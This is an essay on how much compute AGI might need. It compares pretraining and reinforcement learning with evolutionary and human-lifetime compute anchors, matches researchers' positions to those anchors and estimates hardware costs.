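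This supports Patel's view that a genome doesn't contain a finished brain, but it doesn't show that animals inherit only a learning algorithm. A short rule can produce a complicated network, and Zador mainly argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Deer mice raised by another deer mouse species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Animals therefore inherit some skills as well as ways of learning, despite the genomic bottleneck. Karpathy's zebra is a fair example.

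Pretraining has no bottleneck comparable to the genome. If GPT-4 has 1e12 parameters, as Ord estimates, and each takes 16 bits, the finished network holds about 2,700 times as much data as the human genome. A developer who starts reinforcement learning from a pretrained model passes on all of this data. The network therefore has plenty of room to store facts, which reduces the pressure to find general rules.

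Karpathy accepted much of this. He told Patel that during pretraining a model picks up knowledge and also develops small internal algorithms, such as those behind in-context learning. He thinks only the algorithms are needed. Too much knowledge may even hold models back, since agents do badly on tasks unlike what is on the internet. He would like researchers to strip out most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody has yet shown how to separate the knowledge from the algorithms, so we don't know how much of pretraining resembles evolution's contribution.

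### Learning within life and through culture

Most of what an educated adult can do didn't come from evolution. The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes this point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay on whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities seem to have done. Pope compares humans with an ordinary animal species. In both, each generation learns a great deal over its lifetime, and natural selection then changes the mix of genes slightly. In an ordinary species, what the animals learned is lost when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture, so the next generation starts with better material to learn from.

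The same essay, which also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. These numbers are only illustrative, because a brain update and a generation of natural selection aren't the same kind of unit, and other animals also pass on some of what they learn, for example by imitation. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures, since written mathematics is only a few thousand years old, too little time for natural selection to have produced the ability to do it.

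Text records culture, so on Pope's account pretraining mainly replaces the accumulated learning of earlier generations. Patel drew a similar lesson from Pope's essay. Humans had roughly their present brains 60,000 years ago and needed about 50,000 years to develop enough culture for agriculture, but a language model gets that culture from its training data. Karpathy only partly agreed. He said that models learn from human culture but don't yet have a culture of their own, in which one model writes a book and other models learn from it.

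Evolution's contribution still matters. A chimpanzee raised among books doesn't learn to read them. Something in the human genome lets children absorb culture, and a developer needs a learner with the same ability. Language models clearly have some version of it, because they learn from text, but they need vastly more text than a child does.

Pope also observes that AI developers use little compute on anything like evolution's outer search. They put most of their compute into one large training run and use small models to choose the settings. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final run. Human researchers did most of the searching by thinking and by reading about each other's experiments, and FLOP counts don't include that work.

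### What evolution supplied

The table separates evolution's contributions and asks which of them a developer could get from human text.

| What evolution supplied | Can human text supply it? | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| A learning rule | Partly, as in-context learning | Gradient descent, designed by researchers |
| Drives and rewards | Partly, as descriptions of what people want | Proof checkers, tests and human graders |
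| Architecture | No | Human design and trial and error |
| Innate perception | Partly | Images and video |
| Innate movement | Very little | Recordings of actions, and practice |

The learning rule matters most for an agent that learns from experience. Researchers designed gradient descent without deriving it from text, but pretraining with it produces a faster way for the model to learn, from what is in its context. Patel compared how much information the two kinds of learning store per token. The version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters hold about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times more. That ratio exaggerates the difference in learning, because a single token can't contain 320 kilobytes of information. But it fits Karpathy's description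 of a model's parameters as a hazy recollection and its context as working memory. Pretraining hasn't supplied a way to move lessons from the context into the parameters, as a person does when a new skill becomes permanent.

It is harder to decide whether pretraining replaces animals' innate drives. Hunger, pain and curiosity give animals a reward signal long before they have any offspring. A model that has read about human goals can judge whether a piece of work meets them, so text can help developers build a reward, but it doesn't make the model seek anything out. Karpathy lists fun and curiosity among the ideas that AI researchers could still borrow from animals.

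It isn't clear how much inherited rewards matter for intellectual work. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he finds he predicts himself and others better by assuming that people do use it to solve problems. His evidence is thin, but Karpathy's view also rests on intuition. If Karpathy is right, copying human drives would not be enough, and developers would also need to discover how people learn to solve problems.

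Architecture comes almost entirely from researchers, who have sometimes borrowed it from biology. Zador's example is the convolutional network, an image-recognition design partly inspired by the visual cortex. It uses the same detectors in every part of a picture, so it can recognize a cat wherever the cat appears. Zador thought that existing artificial networks represented only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, so evolution may have found better ones that engineers haven't.

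Text helps least with movement. A book can describe how to walk but doesn't contain the signals that a nervous system sends to each muscle. It is less clear how much pretraining helps with perception. Patel suggested that self-driving cars took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which now come with models trained on text and images. Karpathy, who spent five years on the problem, wasn't sure how much of this the models provide. The lack of innate movement isn't a serious gap for AGI defined by cognitive work, though it would be for a robot.

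### Learning from scratch and from a pretrained model

If pretraining solves the cold start problem, a pretrained agent should learn from rewards that an untrained agent can't use. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) tests this without language, in a gridworld (a simple simulated environment made of squares) where rewards are sparse. The study compares two pretrained agents with two that start from scratch. In each pair, one agent can take internal "thinking" steps that call on abilities it already has.

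| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, can think | Learns much faster than the others |
| Pretrained, can't think | Begins to learn, after many more iterations |
| From scratch, can think | Doesn't learn |
| From scratch, can't think | Doesn't learn |

Thinking steps didn't help the agent that had no abilities to call on. The experiment clearly demonstrates a cold start, but it used a tiny world where rewards were too sparse for a beginner. With more frequent rewards, learning from scratch might have worked.

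In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment to test how much text a model must be trained on before reinforcement learning works. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 50 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of it mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then applied reinforcement learning to each copy, rewarding it for correct final answers to maths problems, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

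Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After four billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised that to about 18% in the runs that succeeded. Between four and ten billion tokens, the method was unreliable, and some runs failed to improve at all. After ten billion, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the usual procedure, in which developers first train the model on worked solutions.

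Training a model of this size on four billion tokens takes about 2.4e19 FLOP, which a brain performs in under seven hours. But that much text contains about 30 times as many words as a child takes in by age 13. A useful starting point for simple maths therefore takes very little computation but far more text than a person needs. Earlier research found that the circuits for in-context learning form at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a range that includes four billion. This may be a coincidence, since the models differ, but it fits Karpathy's view that pretraining builds learning algorithms.

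Another result from Bansal and colleagues fits Patel's view better. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, reinforcement learning was less effective. A model four times as large scored higher before and after reinforcement learning but didn't gain more from it. Adding ten billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the original model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. So the model needed relevant knowledge before it could learn from rewards, and training a larger network on the same text didn't make up for the lack of it. An agent that had inherited a powerful general learning algorithm should depend less on having already read about the subject.

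### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes its existing abilities more reliable. If it adds no new abilities, experience can never take an agent far beyond what it learned in pretraining, and human data must contain nearly everything that AGI needs.

The usual test is to give the pretrained model, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves on one attempt, and pass@*k* is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential study that found that reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 without raising pass@*k* when *k* is large, and sometimes lowers pass@*k*. This suggests that the base model could already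 solve those problems and reinforcement learning only made the right answers more frequent.

The test is weaker when it checks only final answers. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that researchers often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23% chance of including the right answer to a given problem. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may therefore have been lucky, and high scores at large *k* are weak evidence that it knew how to solve the problems.

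Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what changes during training. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, with reinforcement learning on maths problems. They then generated answers using both models, comparing each model's most likely next token at every step. If the two tokens matched, the base model sampled the next token at random as usual. If they differed, the trained model's most likely token was used. They differed at only about 4% of tokens. The table shows the share of 120 AIME problems solved on a single attempt.

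| How the answer is written | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

When the base model borrowed 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough to recover about a third of the gain. This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the necessary mathematics and could write 96% of a correct solution if it was steered at the right moments.

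This result isn't evidence that the base model could have made the trained model's choices on its own. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, and the trained model made roughly 250 of the choices in each. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the base model favour answers to which it already gave a high probability, but this brought no consistent gain on AIME. Fixed rules for inserting words that the trained model often used, such as "Wait", didn't reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices either.

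Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the model was first trained on worked solutions. If it was, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell, as in the studies that found no new abilities. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They suspect that training on worked solutions narrows what the model tries. Zhang and colleagues' trained model had also skipped that step, and with 16 attempts per problem it solved 40% of the AIME set, compared with 30% for the base model. But 16 or 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would catch up with more.

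New abilities could also come from combining old ones, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so in any realistic test it will appear unable to solve it. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 12% of the time. It can now solve a problem it practically never solved before, only because it does familiar steps more reliably.

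Getting the model to that point is difficult because a problem it never solves produces no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* gives this as the reason standard training stalls at the limit of a model's ability, and argues that a curriculum can extend that limit. In the example, a developer could start with problems of two or three steps and work up. Longer training may also help. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning makes some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. The paper itself controls exactly what a model sees in pretraining to study how this determines which strategies reinforcement learning can later select.

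Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add something to pretraining. It can probably combine skills learned in pretraining into new abilities, and do so repeatedly if someone arranges the problems well. But in all these language-model experiments, the original skills came from human text. The experiments don't show that reinforcement learning could build those skills itself with a reasonable amount of compute, which is what an agent without pretraining would need.

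### An accounting example

Suppose a developer spends 5e26 FLOP on pretraining, about 24 times as much as GPT-4's training took. Compared with the two biological totals, that is

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{24}} = 500 \text{ raw lifetimes}$$

and

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{41}} = \frac{1}{2 \times 10^{14}} \text{ of the evolution anchor}$$

Evolution's estimated 1e41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the compute used for pretraining, but this ratio doesn't show whether the two processes produced the same thing. Without evidence that they did, we can't conclude that pretraining does evolution's job with 200 trillion times less compute, or that it has saved the developer nearly all of 1e41 FLOP.

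The low compute requirement also depends on work other people have already done. Suppose the training text is a hundred trillion tokens, or about 8e13 words, and people wrote it at 30 words a minute. Their brains would have performed roughly 1.5e29 FLOP while writing, 300 times as much as the pretraining run. Those people also had to grow up and learn from earlier generations first.

| What is counted | FLOP |
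|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 5e26 |
| Writing the text | ~1.5e29 |
| Raising a billion authors to adulthood | ~1e33 |
| The lives of everyone who has ever lived (about 1e11 people) | At most ~1e35 |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | ~1e41 |

A developer doesn't have to repeat any of this computation to get what the text contains, because the text already exists. But what people put into text is mostly the product of human lives and culture, which account for at most a millionth of the evolution anchor. Nearly all of the anchor's computation took place in small animals, which left no text. Some of what evolution produced in that time shows up indirectly in how people think and write, but some, such as the brain's learning rule, may hardly show up at all.

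A more useful way to do the accounting is to add up what the developer still has to pay for:

$$C = P + R + S$$

*P* is the compute for pretraining, *R* is the compute for learning from experience, and *S* is the compute for finding anything that neither text nor human designers can supply. If text and designers supply everything, *S* is zero and the evolution anchor adds nothing to the estimate. If the missing piece is a compact learning rule that takes as much compute to find as Cotra's genome anchor, *S* is about 3e33 and *P* is too small to matter. If pretraining doesn't help with the search and engineers can search no more efficiently than evolution did, *S* is 1e41.

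Even if pretraining removed 99.9999% of the evolution anchor, the remaining search would still take 1e35 FLOP. For *S* to be no larger than the pretraining run, pretraining would have to remove all but one part in 2e14. However, some parts of evolution's work take less compute to reproduce than others. Natural selection may have taken hundreds of millions of years to find something that an engineer can write in a page of code, so a missing piece could take little compute to supply.

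A learning rule small enough to fit in the genome's 750 megabytes could still take a lot of compute to find. It would be easy to copy once someone had it, but a short answer can be very hard to find, just as the combination to a good safe is hard to guess even though it is only a few digits long.

An inefficiency factor taken from a language model's total training compute already includes pretraining, so adding *P* would count pretraining twice. Adding *P* to *R* is safe only if *R* measures learning after pretraining.

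Measuring how much compute pretraining saves would require training two learners to the same level of general ability, one with human data and one without, and comparing the compute each used. The gridworld study comes closest to this design, but its agents without pretraining never learned the task, so the saving could not be measured. Nobody has yet trained either kind of learner to general intelligence.

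## Choosing the anchor that fits each position

Researchers who argue about the route to AGI rarely name an anchor. They describe how they expect a general intelligence to learn, and the answers to three questions turn that description into an amount of compute:

1. Who supplies the learning rule: human designers, human data or an automated search?
2. How efficiently does the learner learn, compared with a person?
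3. Does it start from human data?

Total compute is the sum of pretraining (*P*), learning from experience (*R*) and search (*S*), and each answer mainly affects one of these terms. The source of the learning rule determines *S*, the learner's efficiency determines *R*, and the use of human data determines *P*. The terms usually differ by orders of magnitude, so the total is close to the largest one.

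| Learning rule comes from | Efficiency | Human data? | Anchor or range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Close to a person's | No | Lifetime, ~1e24 |
| Designers | Like present systems | No | Lifetime with a factor of 20 to 30,000, 2e25 to 3e28, or a neural network anchor, 1e31 to 1e38 |
| Human data | Like present systems | Yes | Short-horizon neural network, ~1e31 |
| Automated search, better than nature's | Close to a person's once found | Optional | Between the lifetime and evolution anchors |
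| Automated search, no better than nature's | Close to a person's once found | No | Evolution, ~1e41 |

The second row has two ranges because the evidence for the factor of 20 to 30,000 comes mostly from models that learned from human text. An agent without that text may need much more compute, so the row also includes Cotra's neural network anchors.

### Sutton's general learner

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described his design for an agent with four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function predicts how much reward will follow, a perception component works out the agent's current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action will do to the world. All four learn continually from a single stream of sensations, actions and rewards, with no separate training phase. *S* is small because people would write only this general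 design and the agent would acquire the knowledge.

Sutton also rejects human data as a starting point. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the outside world, so it gets no feedback in ordinary use on whether it said the right thing. Patel suggested that imitation could still give an agent a reasonable first approach to problems, which it would then improve through experience. Sutton accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. In practice, he said, researchers who do so become attached to it and lose to people whose methods make better use of growing compute.

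That is an argument about researchers' habits, and it doesn't show that pretraining wastes compute. But if Sutton's learner were as efficient as a brain, it could reach adult ability with 1e24 FLOP. A pretraining run of 5e26 FLOP would use 500 times as much, so pretraining saves compute only if the learner is much less efficient than a brain.

Sutton says that present learners generalise poorly. What an agent learns in one situation should improve what it does in others, and he told Patel, "We don't have any methods that are good at that." He thinks that when a deep learning system generalises well, it is because researchers tried different designs until one worked. Gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that also work on new ones. Training on something new often destroys what a network already knew. The raw lifetime anchor therefore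 describes the learner Sutton wants to build, but with present methods his position belongs in the second row of the table.

Where it falls in that row depends partly on how quickly the agent gets feedback. Patel gave the example of a startup that pays off only after ten years. Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent, in which the agent learns from changes in its own predictions. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that increase in confidence serves as a reward for the capture before the game ends. If this worked for startups, an agent could pursue a ten-year goal with feedback every few seconds. In Cotra's terms, the horizon would be short instead of long, which would lower the estimate from about 1e38 to 1e31 FLOP.

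Temporal difference learning needs good predictions, however. A chess program can learn which captures lead to wins by playing millions of games, but an agent can't learn to judge a startup's progress by founding millions of companies. People judge progress on a first startup by generalising from other experience, which Sutton says no method does well. Temporal difference learning is therefore a good reason to doubt the long-horizon anchor if the agent can generalise, but only a weak reason otherwise.

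Patel also asked whether rewards carry enough information to teach an agent everything it needs on a job, a worry close to Ord's. Sutton replied that the agent learns from everything it senses, because each time it acts, it can compare what happened with what its transition model predicted, even when it gets no reward. Ord's factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is for language models that learn only from success or failure at the end of a task, so it doesn't apply to Sutton's design.

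He also expects developers to train a digital mind once and copy it, whereas every human child has to start again, so one lifetime of compute could serve any number of agents. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If so, researchers could look for the missing algorithm with small agents and use a human lifetime of compute only after finding it.

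### Silver's superlearner

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build something similar. Sequoia Capital describes a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, "in a world built to teach it". Without pretraining, an agent that begins with motor skills must also learn some of what a foal inherits, unless its designers build that in. If its world is a simulation, the compute for running it also belongs in *R*.

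The company has a partnership with Google Cloud for computing power, according to Fortune (2026), and is working with NVIDIA to design infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. These deals suggest that Silver expects to need a lot of compute, but they don't show whether he expects 1e26 FLOP or 1e30.

It is also unclear who he thinks will supply the learning rule. If he expects people to design it, his position matches Sutton's. But Silver also co-authored DiscoRL, the best-known attempt to have computers discover a learning rule. Someone who expects that approach to produce the superlearner has to include the compute for the search as well as for the agent's lifetime.

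### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Sutton that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, but he wants to replace them with systems that learn how the world works mainly by watching it. These systems would predict an abstract description of what comes next in a video, rather than every pixel, and plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He gives reinforcement learning only a small role because he thinks trial and error takes too many trials.

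Here human designers supply the learning rule and the data come from the senses, although people choose and film much of the available video. The lifetime anchor is again the natural match. The next moment of video shows almost at once whether a prediction was right, so there is little reason to use a long horizon.

In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 1e14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. This comparison makes children's learning look less remarkable, but successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so those bytes contain far less than 1e14 bytes of new information.

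LeCun's position can be tested with little compute. A brain performs about 6e22 FLOP in the roughly 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake, which is less than AlphaStar used. If LeCun had an architecture that learned as efficiently as a child, a training run of that size should give it a four-year-old's common sense. The nearest evidence is Dreamer 4, which learned mostly from video but used at least 2.5 times a person's compute. For now, his position needs a factor well above 1 on the human-lifetime anchor.

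### Imitation as the main source of ability

People who expect imitation to be enough answer all three questions differently. Their learning rule is in-context learning, which pretraining on human data produces, and they take its efficiency from present systems. Most of them also expect some training on experience. When Patel put their case to Sutton, he said they agree that most future compute will go to learning from experience and only want a language model as the starting point. Karpathy's idea that pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution also fits this position.

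The short-horizon neural network anchor is the closest match for AGI built on a language model, because a model that predicts text gets feedback on every token. The human-lifetime anchor is too low, since the model trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. That text also supplies part of what an evolutionary search would have to find, so the evolution anchor is too high.

Its median of 1e31 FLOP also assumes a model with about 3e14 parameters, far more than present models have. Many people who expect imitation to suffice think a much smaller network would be enough. Under Cotra's formula, compute grows as the parameter count to the power 1.8, if compute per subjective second grows in proportion to model size. A model with 1e13 parameters and a horizon of one second would take about 1.4e28 FLOP, nearly 500 times less than the full-sized model. A forecaster should therefore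 ask how large a model a person has in mind before applying the 1e31 figure to their view.

*R* can exceed *P* if later training uses tasks with slow feedback. Someone who thinks a pretrained model must still practise running companies for years at a time needs a medium or long horizon for that training, so the short-horizon anchor no longer fits their position.

### Automated search as a test of the evolution anchor

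Researchers have run small versions of the outer search that the evolution anchor assumes, so we can compare the compute they used with what they found.

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) discovers a reinforcement learning rule without a person writing it. A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the usual equations. It takes in an agent's rewards and predictions and determines how to update the agent. The meta-network starts out random, so at first its updates aren't useful. Many agents then learn from these updates, each in its own environment, and the system adjusts the meta-network based on how well they do so that future agents will learn better. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance, and some of these came to anticipate large rewards.

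The rule found by searching on 57 Atari games also worked in two sets of environments that were not part of the search. Oh and colleagues then added those sets to the search, bringing the total to 103 environments, and tested the new rule on three more games. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and that adding more varied environments to the search improved the rule.

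The search used remarkably little compute. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, gives the hardware for the larger run as 2,048 TPUv3 cores for 60 hours. A TPUv3 chip has two cores and performs at most about 1.2e14 FLOP/s, so the total was no more than

$$2048 \times 6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 2.2 \times 10^{5}\ \text{s} \approx 3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 3% of the raw human-lifetime anchor, and less compute than evolution performed in a hundredth of a second. Either this kind of search is far more efficient than natural selection, or the rule it found is far easier to find than the brain's.

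Both are probably true. The meta-network improves by gradient descent, so every trial provides a direction for improvement, whereas natural selection depends on useful mutations arising. People also supplied the games, the structure of the agents and the form of the rule. But agents using the rule don't learn like people, since the published Atari tests gave each agent 200 million steps, at least 500 times the practice a human tester gets on Atari 100k, however steps are counted.

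Gaspard, an independent researcher, also tested the released rule with small networks that read the state of a game directly. After 4 million steps, it beat DQN, a design more than a decade old, on only two of six tasks. The test used much less practice and smaller networks than the original, so it may understate how well DiscoRL works. Still, a rule as general as the one children inherit should work under those conditions too.

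Counting lifetimes gives some idea of how much compute a more ambitious search would need. According to Gaspard, the 57-game search found its best rule after about 34 billion steps, and each agent lived for 20 million to 200 million steps, so the search took between 170 and 1,700 agent lifetimes. If a search for a brain-like learner took as many lifetimes at 1e24 FLOP each, it would need about 2e26 to 2e27 FLOP, plus the compute for adjusting the meta-network. This estimate is optimistic, because a learner that can master any profession is presumably harder to find than one that plays Atari. But even with a million times more lifetimes, the search would need about 1e33 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor.

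The most important unknown is how fast the discovered rules improve as search compute grows. Suppose that a rule like DiscoRL's needs 500 times as much practice as a person. If each tenfold increase in search compute halved the practice required, matching a person would take nine such increases, for a total of 3e31 FLOP. If each increase instead cut the practice tenfold, the search would need only about 1.5e25 FLOP. No one has published a measurement of this rate across many orders of magnitude. Forecasters would learn more about the evolution anchor from that measurement than from a better count of nematodes.

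Searches may not need compute-heavy environments either. For GREMLIN, Gaspard replaced human-designed games with 16 worlds made of random neural networks and ran the search for about 616 GPU-hours. New agents learned better with the resulting rule than with the untrained one on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, though DQN beat it on those six. A search can therefore improve a learning rule using artificial worlds, but a single small run can't show whether these worlds are rich enough to produce a competitive rule.

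### Search guided by language models

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches among computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. A language model proposes changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and further changes build on the better versions. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

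AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidates, compared with the millions tried by an earlier system, FunSearch, so it is practical to spend around 100 compute-hours testing each one. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each on a chip performing 1e14 FLOP/s would use 1.8e23 FLOP, less than a fifth of a raw lifetime.

AlphaEvolve can also improve the search itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used it to write search programs, which then searched through large numbers of mathematical constructions using little compute. This is a small example of an outer search that designs a better inner process.

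Most of its reported gains in AI, though, are in how fast computers run existing methods. Google's Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) credit it with cutting the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Both come from the company that sells the tool. Even if the figures are accurate, faster training doesn't mean a model learns more from each experience.

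Two studies applied this kind of search directly to learning algorithms. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms that learn games with hidden information, such as poker. The search started from a strong human-made algorithm and used four small games. Across those four games and 14 new ones, one of the resulting algorithms was the hardest to exploit in 15 of the 18. But much of its complexity only helped on the four training games. A simpler version that kept just three of its ideas did much worse on those games and slightly better on the others. An outer search can overfit like any other learner, so the variety of its environments matters as much as the amount of compute.

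The other study, *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), began with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and improved the starting program in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% for the three algorithms tested. When it started from stronger open-source code on nine of the tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%. Much of the larger improvement apparently came from rediscovering what good engineers already knew.

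Testing was the main use of compute. On one robot-arm task, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random starting points, so a single run could easily give the search a misleading score. Testing all 230 candidates fully would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. Giving every candidate a short trial and only the best ones a full trial reduced this to 87. Natural selection also shortens testing when unfit animals die young.

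These language-model searches all start from human knowledge. The model that proposes changes was trained on much of what people have written about algorithms, and the first program is usually a human design. If such a search succeeded, it would show that human knowledge plus a modest search can supply a learning rule, which would count against using 1e41 FLOP. We would still learn little about how much compute a search would need without that knowledge. No automated search has yet produced a learner with a person's sample efficiency across many subjects, so these results don't rule out the evolution anchor.

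### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay on biological forecasts, Yudkowsky estimated that the compute needed for AGI lies somewhere between evolution's total and a childhood's, and that new methods move it towards the childhood end over time. But he thought this range was of very little use to forecasters, because machines use compute so differently from brains. He compared the method to predicting AGI from the brain's 20-watt power consumption. Computers passed 20 watts long ago without becoming intelligent, because they use the energy in other ways.

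The comparison is unfair to Carlsmith's figure, which estimates the compute a computer would need to do the brain's work. It is fairer to the rest of the calculation, since no one knows what inefficiency factor an undiscovered method will have. Training compute predicts performance quite well within one method, such as training larger language models on more text, but it doesn't help predict when a better method will arrive.

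Yudkowsky expects people to find better learning rules but won't say in advance how efficient they will be. His view therefore fits a wide range of compute estimates rather than a single anchor, with more weight on the lower estimates over time. Nothing in his argument supports choosing the logarithmic midpoint between 1e24 and 1e41 FLOP, which is about 3e32, and that figure should fall with each new method.

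### What would refute each match

| Position | Main assumption | Anchor or range (FLOP) | Observation that would refute the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, and Silver if people design the rule | A general learner can learn as much per hour as a person | Lifetime, ~1e24, or 2e25 and above at present efficiency | A finished learner of this kind gets 1e28 FLOP of varied experience and still can't pick up new jobs |
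| Silver, if automated search finds the rule | A modest search can find an efficient learner | Search plus one lifetime, perhaps ~1e27 | Search compute grows a thousandfold and new agents need nearly as much practice as before |
| LeCun | Predicting sensory data supplies common sense | Lifetime, with a factor measured on video models | A model watches far more video than a child sees and still plans worse than a four-year-old |
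| Imitation is enough | Human data supply a good enough way to learn | Short-horizon neural network, ~1e31, or ~1e28 for a smaller model | Models trained well beyond the chosen figure still can't learn unfamiliar work |
| Developers must repeat evolution's search | Neither people nor text can supply the learning rule | Evolution, ~1e41 as a soft upper bound and ~1e35 as a central guess | A designed or discovered learner matches human sample efficiency across many subjects for under 1e31 |
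| Yudkowsky | New methods change how much compute is needed | No single anchor, with weight moving from 1e41 towards 1e24 | Several new methods arrive and the compute needed for a given ability barely falls |

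## Comparing lifetime-scale compute with existing hardware

If a machine could learn as efficiently as a brain, it would need about 1e24 FLOP, and developers already have the hardware for that. Take the H100, an NVIDIA chip that AI developers have used widely since 2023. It performs at most about 1e15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that, or 4e14 FLOP/s. At that rate, one lifetime takes

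$$\frac{10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}}{4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{chip-seconds}$$

or about 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $1.4 million. A more recent price comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He quotes Karpathy's figure of $73 for three hours on eight H100s, about $3 per chip-hour, which raises the cost to $2.1 million. NVIDIA's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same precision, so it is the cheaper choice if it rents for less than about $7 an hour.

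According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million H100-hours, 44 times as many as a lifetime needs. At six FLOP per parameter per token and about 15 trillion tokens, each chip averaged 3.3e14 FLOP/s, so the assumed 4e14 FLOP/s is only slightly optimistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which is about four times the chip-hours for a lifetime. Few developers publish such figures for their largest models, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes.

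Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware for a capability already exists and only the algorithm is missing. The size of the overhang depends on the inefficiency factor. The table uses $3 per chip-hour and a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size xAI reached in 2024.

| Inefficiency factor | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Runs per year on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e24 | $2.1 million | ~1,260 |
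| 20 | 2e25 | $42 million | ~63 |
| 1,000 | 1e27 | $2.1 billion | ~1.3 |
| 30,000 | 3e28 | $63 billion | One every 24 years |

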